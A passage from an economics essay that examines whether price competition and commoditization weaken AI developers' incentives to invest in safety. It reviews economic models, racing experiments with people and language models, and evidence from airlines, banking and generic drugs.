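A developer that cares only about profit will pay for safety, like any other quality of its product, as long as the spending brings in extra revenue or prevents larger losses. Falling prices can change that calculation even for a developer that isn't racing anyone.

### Promises that customers can't check

Customers can rarely inspect a model's safety before they buy, so they have to trust that the developer tested it properly and still runs the filters it advertised. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyzes when a company that places no value on honesty would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them. In the paper's economic model, customers discover poor quality only after buying, but then they warn everyone else, and nobody trusts the company again.

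A company keeps its promise to make a high-quality product only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. When competition pushes the price down to the cost of making that product, the company has no future profits to lose, so it cheats.

Suppose a developer spends 100 a year on each customer, including 20 on safety work that the customer can't see. It charges 110 and makes a profit of 10. If it secretly stopped the safety work, it would save 20 this year, but its customers would find out by the end of the year and leave. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the lost profits are worth 100 today, so the developer would lose money by stopping. If a price war cut the price to 101, the lost profits would be worth only 10, so stopping would be profitable because it saves 20.

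The developer stops keeping its promise once the price falls below 102. This is different from the budget effect, because at 101 the developer could still afford the safety work and make a profit but no longer has enough reason to pay for it.

The profit needed to keep the promise depends on what the developer expects to happen next:

| Situation | Yearly profit per customer needed |
|---|---|
| Customers find out after one year | 2 |
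| Customers find out after three years | 6.6 |
| Customers find out after one year, but rivals will eliminate the developer's profits two years after that | 11.5 |
| Customers find out after one year, and their number grows by 5 percent a year | 0.95 |

Rapid imitation can therefore lead a company to break a promise it would have kept after a price cut, while growing demand helps to prevent this. Klein and Leffler add that if customers also knew exactly when the company would stop selling, no price would be high enough to keep it honest. Customers would expect it to cheat in its last year, which would remove its reason to be honest the year before, and so on back to the present.

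In the model, customers who understand this refuse to pay for high quality below the price that makes the promise believable, so a price war can't push the price of high quality below that level. This requires customers to want the hidden work and to know roughly what it costs. Few buyers of AI models are likely to know the cost of a filter that protects other people.

The profit a developer stands to lose is its revenue minus the costs it could still avoid or recover, so money already sunk into training or advertising isn't subtracted. A developer with Anthropic's gross margin of about 85 percent therefore has a lot to lose, even in a quarter when it reports an operating loss. But the gross margin overstates what is at stake, because the developer will also have to pay for new models to keep its customers. A company with many products may have more to lose than its AI profits suggest, if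 customers who felt cheated by its model would stop buying its other products too.

### Damage larger than the company

People harmed by a model they never bought can't punish its developer by taking their business elsewhere, but they may be able to sue. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why the threat of a lawsuit can be too weak to deter a company from taking risks. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than it owns.

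Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. It prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying for society. A developer that would lose its entire $60 billion value in the disaster would buy the precaution, because it reduces the developer's expected loss by $60 million. If lower profits reduced the developer's value to $40 billion, the expected saving would be only $40 million, and the developer would skip the precaution.

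This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. The $40 billion developer could then spend $50 million to avoid an expected payment of $80 million, so it would take the precaution after all. But a court would have to know what proper care is, and there is little agreement about that for frontier models.

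*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews later research on how companies behave when they might go bankrupt. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the theory comes from other economists. Evans and Gilpatric point out that a bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its current assets. In their model, a company that sees an accident as the main threat to its survival may take more care than is socially worthwhile. A company that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than Shavell's argument alone would imply, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

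A price war could lower a developer's expected profits. The developer would then have less to lose in a rare disaster, and safety spending would become the more immediate danger to it.

### One provider and several client firms

Many AI products pass through two companies. A provider trains a general model, and a client firm, such as a travel agency, adapts it and deals with the public. Tsoy models how much each spends on safety when one provider serves several competing clients.

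The provider moves first by choosing how much safety training to give the model. Each client then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. A client's cost per sale is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the client adds. The provider's data is less relevant to the client's task, so the formula discounts it with an exponent *ρ* between 0 and 1. The second part is the cost of accidents, such as bad legal advice. *β* sets how quickly accidents fall as data increases, and *b* sets how expensive they are. The remaining costs, *a*, don't depend on safety training.

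In the main version of the model, clients bear the whole cost of accidents, so the provider cares about safety only because clients will pay more for a safer AI model.

Each client has a target level of safety, beyond which more training costs more than it saves. If the provider supplies less than the target, the client makes up the difference; otherwise, the client adds nothing.

The provider pays the full cost of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit, because it and the client split the gains from each deal according to their bargaining power. A provider with less bargaining power earns less from each improvement and therefore invests less. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to invest more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has already decided how much to invest.

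The effect on total safety depends on who was doing the safety work. The table shows the results of Tsoy's formulas for clients whose target is 10, with *ρ* = 0.5, *β* = 1, equal data costs for both sides and a fixed subscription fee.

| Clients | Provider's share of the gains | Provider's contribution to safety | Each client's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 10 |
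| 10 | 40% | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 | 80% | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 40% | 8 | 2 | 10 |

With 10 clients, the provider's loss of bargaining power shifts work to the clients without making the product less safe. With 40 clients, the provider initially exceeds the safety target because one round of training serves so many customers. As it loses bargaining power, total safety falls, but only until the clients start to contribute.

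The provider invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token. A fee per token raises a client's cost on every sale, so the client sells less and the provider recovers less of its investment.

### What competition does to the clients

Competition among the clients has two opposite effects, one of which is to raise spending on safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains when customers switch to it, but the industry as a whole does not, so each client spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profits. If *β* is 1 and there are five clients with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0, unrelated, to 1, identical), each client's target is about 50 percent above the level that maximizes joint profits.

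But competition also reduces each client's sales, and a client with fewer sales saves less by preventing accidents. Increasing the number of clients from five to ten lowers each one's target by about 19 percent in this example. Making the products more alike also lowers the target at first, by up to 26 percent with five clients. The target rises again as the products become nearly identical, but only by about one percentage point. So competing clients spend more than the industry would choose, but generally less than they would with less competition.

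Total safety can still rise with the number of clients, because more clients pay the provider for the same training. Adding a client tends to reduce total safety when there are few, but increases it once there are enough for the provider to do all the safety work.

Tsoy's main model has one AI provider, so these results describe competition among companies that use AI and offer little evidence about competition among developers. The model also excludes catastrophic risk.

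### Several providers

In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a case with several providers. A client that can turn to a rival negotiates a lower fee, but the original provider's investment in safety stays the same.

Suppose a deal creates 100 of value and the provider gets half, or 50. If the client could get 60 from a rival's model, only 40 is left to divide, and the provider gets 20. If the provider then makes its model safer and this adds 10 to the value of the deal, its fee rises by 5 with or without the rival, so it has the same incentive to make the improvement.

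The effect of commoditization on safety therefore depends on how it weakens the provider. If it reduces the provider's share of each extra gain, the provider invests less. If it only gives customers a better alternative, the provider loses income but invests as much as before. The second case seems closer to a market where customers can choose between similar models.

However, the result holds only if something makes switching difficult, such as software a client has built around one model. If switching were easy, providers would undercut each other until they earned nothing from their clients, and then leave the market. The argument also assumes that the rival's offer doesn't improve when the provider's model becomes safer. If the rival copies the improvement, the provider can no longer charge for it.

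Open-weight models also lower fees without changing how much a provider invests if it keeps its clients. A client that switches to an open-weight model loses the provider's safety training and has to do all the safety work itself. In the example with 40 clients and a strong provider, switching would lower that client's safety from 11.7 to 10. This market-share effect is small, and it arises even though every company is trying to avoid accidents.

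### Safety as a selling point

Interchangeable products might also encourage developers to compete on safety. If two AI models do the same work at the same price, even a small advantage in safety could decide which one a customer buys. Trout reports that in some economic models this competition pushes safety above the socially efficient level. In these models, sellers of distinctive products behave more like monopolists and spend too little on safety.

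The argument holds only if buyers can observe safety. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and each could add a protection that costs 3 per customer and is worth 5 to each customer. If customers can verify the protection, the developer that adds it can charge 4 more and still attract every customer, so its rival has to add it too. If they can't verify it, the developer that leaves it out can charge up to 3 less and attract every customer. In both cases, customers switch more readily when the products are similar.

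A good reputation can partly replace direct observation, but Trout finds that it works less well as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. That fits Klein and Leffler's argument, since a reputation is worth less when future profits are smaller.

Competition can also discourage safety research that costs the same however many customers benefit. A $100 million project that earns a developer $1 per customer is profitable with 150 million customers. If three developers divide those customers equally, none can recover the cost alone. They could split the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay and then copy the results.

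Outsiders can make safety easier to see. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and its ratings are more credible than carmakers' own claims would be. Trout calls such cooperation among insurers unusual. Testing firms could similarly rate AI models, at least for faults that a standard test can find.

Customers must also want the protection, and few would pay extra for a filter that stops other people from making weapons. They might still choose the developer with the filter if prices were the same, but a small discount from a developer without one could lead them to switch.

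Even if customers can see how safe each model is, some developers may still sell less safe ones. Two developers with equally safe models can compete only on price, so one may prefer to sell a safer, more expensive model while the other serves customers who want the cheapest. Average safety would then depend on how many customers chose each model.

### What minimum standards do

A minimum standard can replace some of the trust that low prices undermine. In the earlier example, a developer whose hidden safety work costs 20 needed a yearly profit of 2 per customer to keep its promise. If a regulator could verify half of that work, cheating would save only 10, and a profit of 1 would be just enough. The developer could then keep its promise at a price of 101, which would otherwise be too low. Klein and Leffler warn that a regulator still has to define good performance in enforceable terms.

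Standards also help when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause, because it has to take the required precautions whatever its assets. Shavell notes that the regulator may not know which precautions to require, and that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may take on projects that aren't worth the danger. Compulsory insurance would charge the company for that risk, but it could make the company less careful if the insurer can't observe the company's precautions.

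In Tsoy's model, a standard for clients has no effect if it is below the level they would choose anyway. A higher standard raises total safety and never reduces the provider's investment. A standard for the provider may only shift work from the clients to the provider. In the example with ten clients and a strong provider, requiring the provider to contribute 5 instead of 4 would lead each client to cut its contribution from 6 to 5, leaving the total at 10. The companies would jointly save a little money because the provider's training serves every client. Requiring a contribution of 7 would cost the provider more than it saved the clients.

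*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and one client. The provider builds an AI model with some level of safety, the client makes it safer, and they share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. A weak safety standard that applies only to the client can make the product less safe, because the provider can put in less effort knowing that the client will have to meet the standard anyway.

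The table works through one of their cases, with the revenue split equally.

| Rule | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Client's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Client must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and client 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the provider and the client each pay for their own safety work but receive only half of the revenue it generates, so both do too little. A weak rule lets the provider stop contributing and leave the client to pay for all the safety work. A stronger pair of rules commits both companies to do more, and both earn more because of it, so they might reasonably ask for regulation.

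Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and treat competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to divide the revenue before the provider does its safety work, so the provider can neglect safety and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain afterward, so a client can demand a lower fee for a less safe AI model.

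In both models, companies leave the market if meeting a standard costs more than they can earn, so falling prices limit how strict the standard can be. Under the stronger pair of rules in the table, each company receives 0.50 in revenue and spends 0.25 on safety. If competition cut their revenue by more than half, both would lose money by complying and would withdraw the product.

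## Experiments on racing and unsafe choices

The economic models assume that companies choose their best move. Experiments in which people play for real money can test whether people behave that way. Few of these experiments involve an AI race, and the most relevant one did not vary the intensity of competition.

### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

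Players also earned a little in each round. The rules come from computer simulations of AI races, such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022), in which companies divide a fixed amount of sales according to their speed. The two players divided 4 points, and a player who chose Safe lost 1 point. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

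But Unsafe moves also put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser faced no such risk, and the winner's setback hurt nobody else.

The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for players who never change their choice:

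| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does better by choosing it too, even at the highest risk. The incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally is even stronger. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move secures the whole prize and, at a maximum risk of 90 percent, raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

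### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe.

Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict Unsafe choices either (p = 0.15).

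Players in the 10 percent condition chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the 60 percent (p = 0.027) or 90 percent (p = 0.016) conditions. But the 10 percent condition was added later with a second wave of recruits, 69 percent of whom were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two conditions. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and allowed for partners influencing each other.

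### Copying a rival

The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the predictions failed. They looked for what predicted an Unsafe choice from the second round onward, using 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Main regression | Also adjusting for the player's first move | Allowing each pair its own overall tendency |
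|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a player who has just chosen Safe and is about level with the rival has a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival also played Safe. If the rival played Unsafe instead, that chance would be 65 percent, based on the middle column. The evidence for this copying is fairly strong, but it is weaker in the last column, which reports the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered.

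The evidence that players are more careful when ahead is much weaker. When both players have just chosen Safe, a one-step lead is associated with a fall in the chance of an Unsafe move from 50 to 43 percent. For players who have just chosen Unsafe themselves, a lead is associated with a higher estimated chance of another Unsafe move. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no sign that leaders play more safely. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the associations as proof that one move caused the next.

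If leaders do play more safely, commoditization should reduce caution, because it leaves fewer companies comfortably ahead. More rivals would also mean more chances for someone to make the first Unsafe move, which others might then copy. But players also copied Safe moves, so restraint could spread too.

The experiment varied only the risk. Each participant had one rival, and every pair had the same prize and the same sales to divide. The results therefore don't directly show whether more intense competition leads people to make less safe choices.

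### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the same two-player race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The models were two small OpenAI models (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three of Google's faster Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 56 percent for people and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models.

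Individual people also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People's sequences covered all eleven, while every Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's.

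Some AI models responded to risk much more than people did. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. This is closer than human behavior to the predictions of the game-theoretic model that accompanied the human experiment. At its main settings, that model predicts 99 percent Unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle risk and 2 percent at the highest. People barely changed their behavior between the middle and highest risks, which is a reason not to take the exact thresholds in economic models of racing too literally.

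Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players.

These larger races come closest to testing falling profits, because more companies had to share the same 4 points of sales. If everyone played Safe, each company earned a third of a point per round with three players, broke even with four, and lost a fifth of a point with five. But the number of rivals, the income per round and the length of the instructions all changed together, so the results can't separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of lower profits. With only 30 races for each model and group size, they can't rule out either effect.

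It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models that raced were easy to steer. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results may be useful to anyone planning to let AI agents make such decisions, but they are poor evidence of how AI company managers behave.

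### Markets where competition did vary

Other laboratory experiments have varied competition without including a race toward a dangerous technology. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the escape-competition effect by varying how much companies earned when their technology was equal. Participants could pay for research that moved them up one step. When companies with equal technology earned less, they invested significantly more in research, while companies that had fallen behind invested less.

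This is the best experimental evidence on one part of commoditization. The experimenters controlled the profits, so they could attribute the change in research to competition. The result supports the argument that a price war makes equal competitors try harder to get ahead, at least when leading is still rewarded. However, participants had no safety measures to cut, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken fewer precautions in order to do the extra research.

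Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied precautions in a market without a race. Participants in Switzerland acted as sellers, buyers and third parties. Sellers could make a cheap product that cost a third party money or a more expensive one that reduced this harm. If buyers cared only about price, the harmful product should have taken over the market.

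In experiments by Bartling and colleagues, many sellers kept offering the responsible product, and many buyers paid extra for it. This behavior generally persisted when the researchers increased competition among sellers or limited what buyers knew. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2019, though Bartling was also involved in it. In that study, spreading the harm over many people instead of concentrating it on a few made only a slight difference, which is mildly encouraging for AI, where the potential victims are numerous and unknown.

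In a related experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that giving buyers more income increased the share of responsible products they bought. Cheaper AI also leaves customers with more money, and some might spend part of the savings on a safer model. But lower prices reduce the income of the companies that pay for safety work.

These markets are evidence that careless sellers do not gain much market share, provided that buyers can recognize the careful ones. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026), a theoretical paper, explains why that condition matters. If buyers know only how responsible an industry is in general, a company bears the whole cost of behaving well but shares the benefit to its reputation with every competitor. Its share of that benefit shrinks as the number of companies grows. Buyers of frontier models may often be in this position. The harm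 in the laboratory was also much simpler than a catastrophe that may never happen.

### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test would add profits to the race and vary them separately from the prize. Researchers would assign groups of players at random to four versions of the game:

| | Large prize for leading | Small prize for leading |
|---|---|---|
| **Level companies earn a lot** | Comparison group | Prize effect alone |
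| **Level companies earn little** | Budget effect and escape competition | Full commoditization |

If players choose Unsafe most often in the bottom-left version, falling profits are dangerous as long as the prize remains. The bottom-right version would show which tendency is stronger when commoditization reduces both profits and the prize.

Lower sales alone would not create a budget effect in the existing game, because players can choose Safe however little they have earned. Halving sales from 4 to 2 points would also reduce the immediate gain from choosing Unsafe only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.2 points, because most of that gain is the saved cost of precautions. In the new game, each company would start with a small reserve and could choose Safe only while it could pay for precautions. With sales halved, a Safe company facing an Unsafe rival would lose 0.2 points a round, so a reserve of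 1 point would last five rounds. Researchers could then distinguish players who switched to Unsafe because they had run out of money from those who switched while they could still afford Safe.

To model imitation, the researchers could let the trailing company catch up automatically after a few rounds, and pay the leader in each round instead of awarding one prize at the end. They could then shorten the delay to see whether people take fewer risks because a lead won't last, or more risks to win it back.

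A setback should also harm people outside the race, as an AI catastrophe would. For example, it could reduce a donation to charity. To measure the market-share effect, the researchers would need participants who act as customers and choose between companies. Pigors and Rockenbach (2015), in *Consumer Social Responsibility*, tested each of five ways of informing buyers about workers' pay in two kinds of market, one with a single seller and one with two sellers competing on price. The same design could vary what customers know about each company's precautions.

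The experiment would have to be larger than Fernández Domingos and Han's, which had between 97 and 136 players in each condition. If players all decided independently, detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in Unsafe play, about the gap between the 10 and 60 percent risk conditions, would take roughly 135 players on each side of the comparison. The real number would be higher because players who copy their rivals don't decide independently.

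## Low profits and safety in airlines, banks, generic drugs and vehicle testing

Managers in older industries have faced falling profits and tougher competition, with far more at stake than a £2 prize. Researchers have compared their companies' finances with records of crashes, bank failures, contaminated drugs and fraudulent tests. These comparisons are less conclusive than an experiment because another factor, such as good management, may affect both profits and safety.

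### Airline profits and accidents

Until 1978 the US government controlled airline fares and routes. When it stopped, critics warned that price competition would force airlines to cut corners on safety.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating profits in the previous year, because a crash would itself lower profits in the year it happened. An operating profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents (p = 0.07). For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

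The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. Because this removes lasting differences between airlines, the result counts against the idea that good management explains both high profits and safe flights. In this comparison, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 13 percent fewer accidents at small airlines, 9 percent fewer at medium-sized ones and 3 percent fewer at large ones, though the last figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in bad years, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may inspect them more closely.

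Accidents per flight nevertheless fell by 54 percent between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after, according to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research. In the 1990 study, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year, so losing 7.6 points of profit margin raised an airline's accident rate by roughly as much as it normally fell in a year. Better aircraft and air traffic control could easily hide an effect of that size in the industry's totals.

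Accidents caused by equipment failure fell by 71 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents overall, according to Rose's review. If airlines had made dangerous cuts to maintenance, these accidents should have become more common. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the earlier maintenance was probably wasteful, so cutting safety spending does not always make a product less safe.

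Cheaper tickets also led some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous than flying. One study estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose considers that implausibly high, but calculates that even a fifth of the estimated shift from driving to flying would save more than 300 lives a year. That exceeds the number of passengers killed on American airlines in any of the ten years before the review. A cheaper product can therefore reduce total harm by drawing customers away from a more dangerous one.

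New airlines had a mixed safety record. From 1979 to 1986, the risk of dying on a domestic flight was about 1 in 870,000 with a group of 19 new airlines and 1 in 11.8 million with established ones. But the new airlines' passenger deaths all came from three crashes, each at a different airline. Most studies that count all accidents, including those without deaths, find that new airlines did no worse than established ones.

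When Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) included more recent years in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, they found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. Rose had already noticed that accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the long-term trend. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but the link disappears in tests that consider only those two variables.

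Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent results, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. They were least safe when their profits were close to the financial target, where a small saving might be enough to reach it. If that is right, a steady fall in profits would not produce a steady fall in safety.

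### Cash shortages and injured workers

An airline with low profits may still have plenty of cash. In 2016 the finance researchers Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw studied cash shortages directly by matching injury records from American workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. They rose when a company unexpectedly lost cash and fell when it unexpectedly gained some.

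These sudden gains and losses make the study better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of rich and poor companies. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's market value fell substantially as its injury rate rose. Shareholders therefore had reason to want safety spending, yet companies short of money seem to have cut it anyway.

This is an unusually clear example of the budget effect, but the effect depends more on cash and access to credit than on reported profit. Elastic's investors, for example, kept funding its development through years of losses. An AI developer in the same position could spend freely on safety despite heavy losses, then have to make sudden cuts if investors lost confidence.

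### Charter value in banking

A bank needs a government license, or charter, to operate. A bank's charter value is the future profits its owners would lose if it failed. The idea resembles Klein and Leffler's argument about promises of quality, except that the owners lose the future profits because the bank fails, not because customers leave.

Suppose a bank earns 4 a year from safe loans. Risky loans would earn it 7 in a good year but bankrupt it one year in ten. The owners would then get nothing, and a deposit insurance fund would repay the customers. Risky loans would therefore earn the owners 6.3 a year on average, 2.3 more than safe loans. But at an interest rate of 10 percent, the safe bank's future profits are worth 40, so a one-in-ten chance of losing them costs the owners 4. This is more than the 2.3 they would gain, so they prefer safe loans.

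Now suppose banks compete for deposits by paying customers more interest, which reduces profits by 2 whichever loans the bank makes. Switching to risky loans then gains the owners 2.5 on average. The future profits of safe lending are worth only 20, so the expected loss from switching is 2, and the owners prefer to gamble.

The economist Michael Keeley used this argument in 1990 to explain why so many American banks had started failing half a century after deposit insurance first allowed them to gamble with other people's money. He argued that restrictions on competition had kept charter values high until states began to relax those restrictions. Among large banking companies, those with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered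 them safer. But good management can also raise a bank's market value, so these comparisons do not prove that competition caused the risk-taking.

In 2000, Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz examined how regulators could discourage banks from taking more risk when competition lowers their profits. Requiring banks to hold more capital gives the owners more to lose today, but capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits and with them the charter value (what the right to keep operating is worth to the owners). In their economic model, regulators can do better by combining a capital requirement with a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors. The ceiling limits price competition and preserves the profits that make banks careful.

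John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló reached the opposite conclusion in 2005 by considering the borrowers. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and a business paying 12 percent interest instead of 6 needs a riskier project to make money. More of these projects fail, so in this model competition makes banks safer by making loans cheaper. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in 2010 that cheaper loans also reduce a bank's income from customers who do repay, which it needs to cover losses on the rest. In their model, a bank's risk of failure can fall and then rise as more competitors enter.

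The evidence doesn't settle the argument. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin studied the removal of barriers to banking between American states and found that competition reduced banks' profits and charter values and made the banks riskier. In the nineteenth century, opening a bank required more capital in towns above a certain population. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck found that banks in towns with the lower requirement lent more and were more likely to fail.

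However, in 2016 Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship on average between competition and stability. The results depended heavily on how researchers measured competition and stability. Charter value can clearly influence a bank's choices, but competition also affects banks in other ways, which can cancel out that influence.

### Generic drugs that look identical

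Generic injectable drugs are probably the closest parallel to a commoditized AI model whose safety work buyers can't see. A hospital gets the same active ingredient from every manufacturer, so it usually buys the cheapest version. The hospital can't see how carefully the factory kept bacteria and metal particles out of the vials.

In 2011, the United States had new shortages of 251 drugs, 73 percent of which were sterile injectables. Woodcock and Wosinska, two officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described a common pattern in which a manufacturer finds contamination and stops a production line to fix it. Hospitals then run short because only a handful of lines make the drug and the other manufacturers have little spare capacity.

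Policy & Medicine's *FDA Drug Shortages* quotes a 2013 paper that identifies the fundamental problem behind drug shortages as "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality". Brand-name manufacturers use similar technology to generic manufacturers, but they earn so much on each dose that an interruption is very expensive. GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* explains that this gives them a stronger incentive to pay for quality systems and spare capacity.

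In testimony to the US Senate, published by Brookings as *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026), Wosinska reported that 11 percent of drugs costing less than $1 were in shortage, compared with 1 percent of those costing $500 or more. Three purchasing groups negotiated for hospitals with more than 80 percent of the country's beds, which gave them great power to push prices down.

According to the testimony, manufacturers under price pressure cut quality-control staff, or have the same people oversee both production and quality, and carry out fewer audits. One production line may switch among 20 to 30 products in a year, and poor cleaning between products can contaminate the next batch. When a test result is doubtful, a company with thin profits has a strong incentive to release the batch.

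Price alone doesn't explain shortages. Tablets may face greater price pressure than injectables, but they run short less often because factories can switch production more easily. In China, drugs that went into shortage did not differ significantly in price from other drugs, according to *The impact of drug shortages on drug prices*. A shortage can also mean that a safety check worked, since shortages often start when a manufacturer stops selling a contaminated product.

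Recalls and reports of harm to patients are more direct measures of safety. A study of 939 recalls by 64 companies, described by Mendoza College of Business, linked greater competition to more recalls for manufacturing problems. It also suggests that competitive pressure leads some companies to avoid discretionary recalls, in which case the recall figures would understate the effect.

*Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) reports that generic drugs made in India had over 50 percent more reports of serious harm than American-made drugs with the same ingredient and form. The difference was particularly clear among older drugs, which earn less. But factories in the two countries differ in many ways besides profit, so only the pattern by drug age points specifically to price pressure.

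Buyers do care somewhat about quality. Ishitani (2025), in *In Defense of the Middleman*, used FDA records from 2000 to 2022 to study the companies that buy drugs for pharmacies. About 57 percent of factories failed an inspection during those years. A recall reduced purchases of the affected drug by 60 percent for up to ten years, but a failed inspection made little difference. Ishitani estimates that buyers will pay about 2 percent more for a 10 percent reduction in the probability of a recall. Buyers were therefore paying mainly for a reliable supply, which matters to their own business, and much less for quality itself.

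### Garages that compete by passing cars

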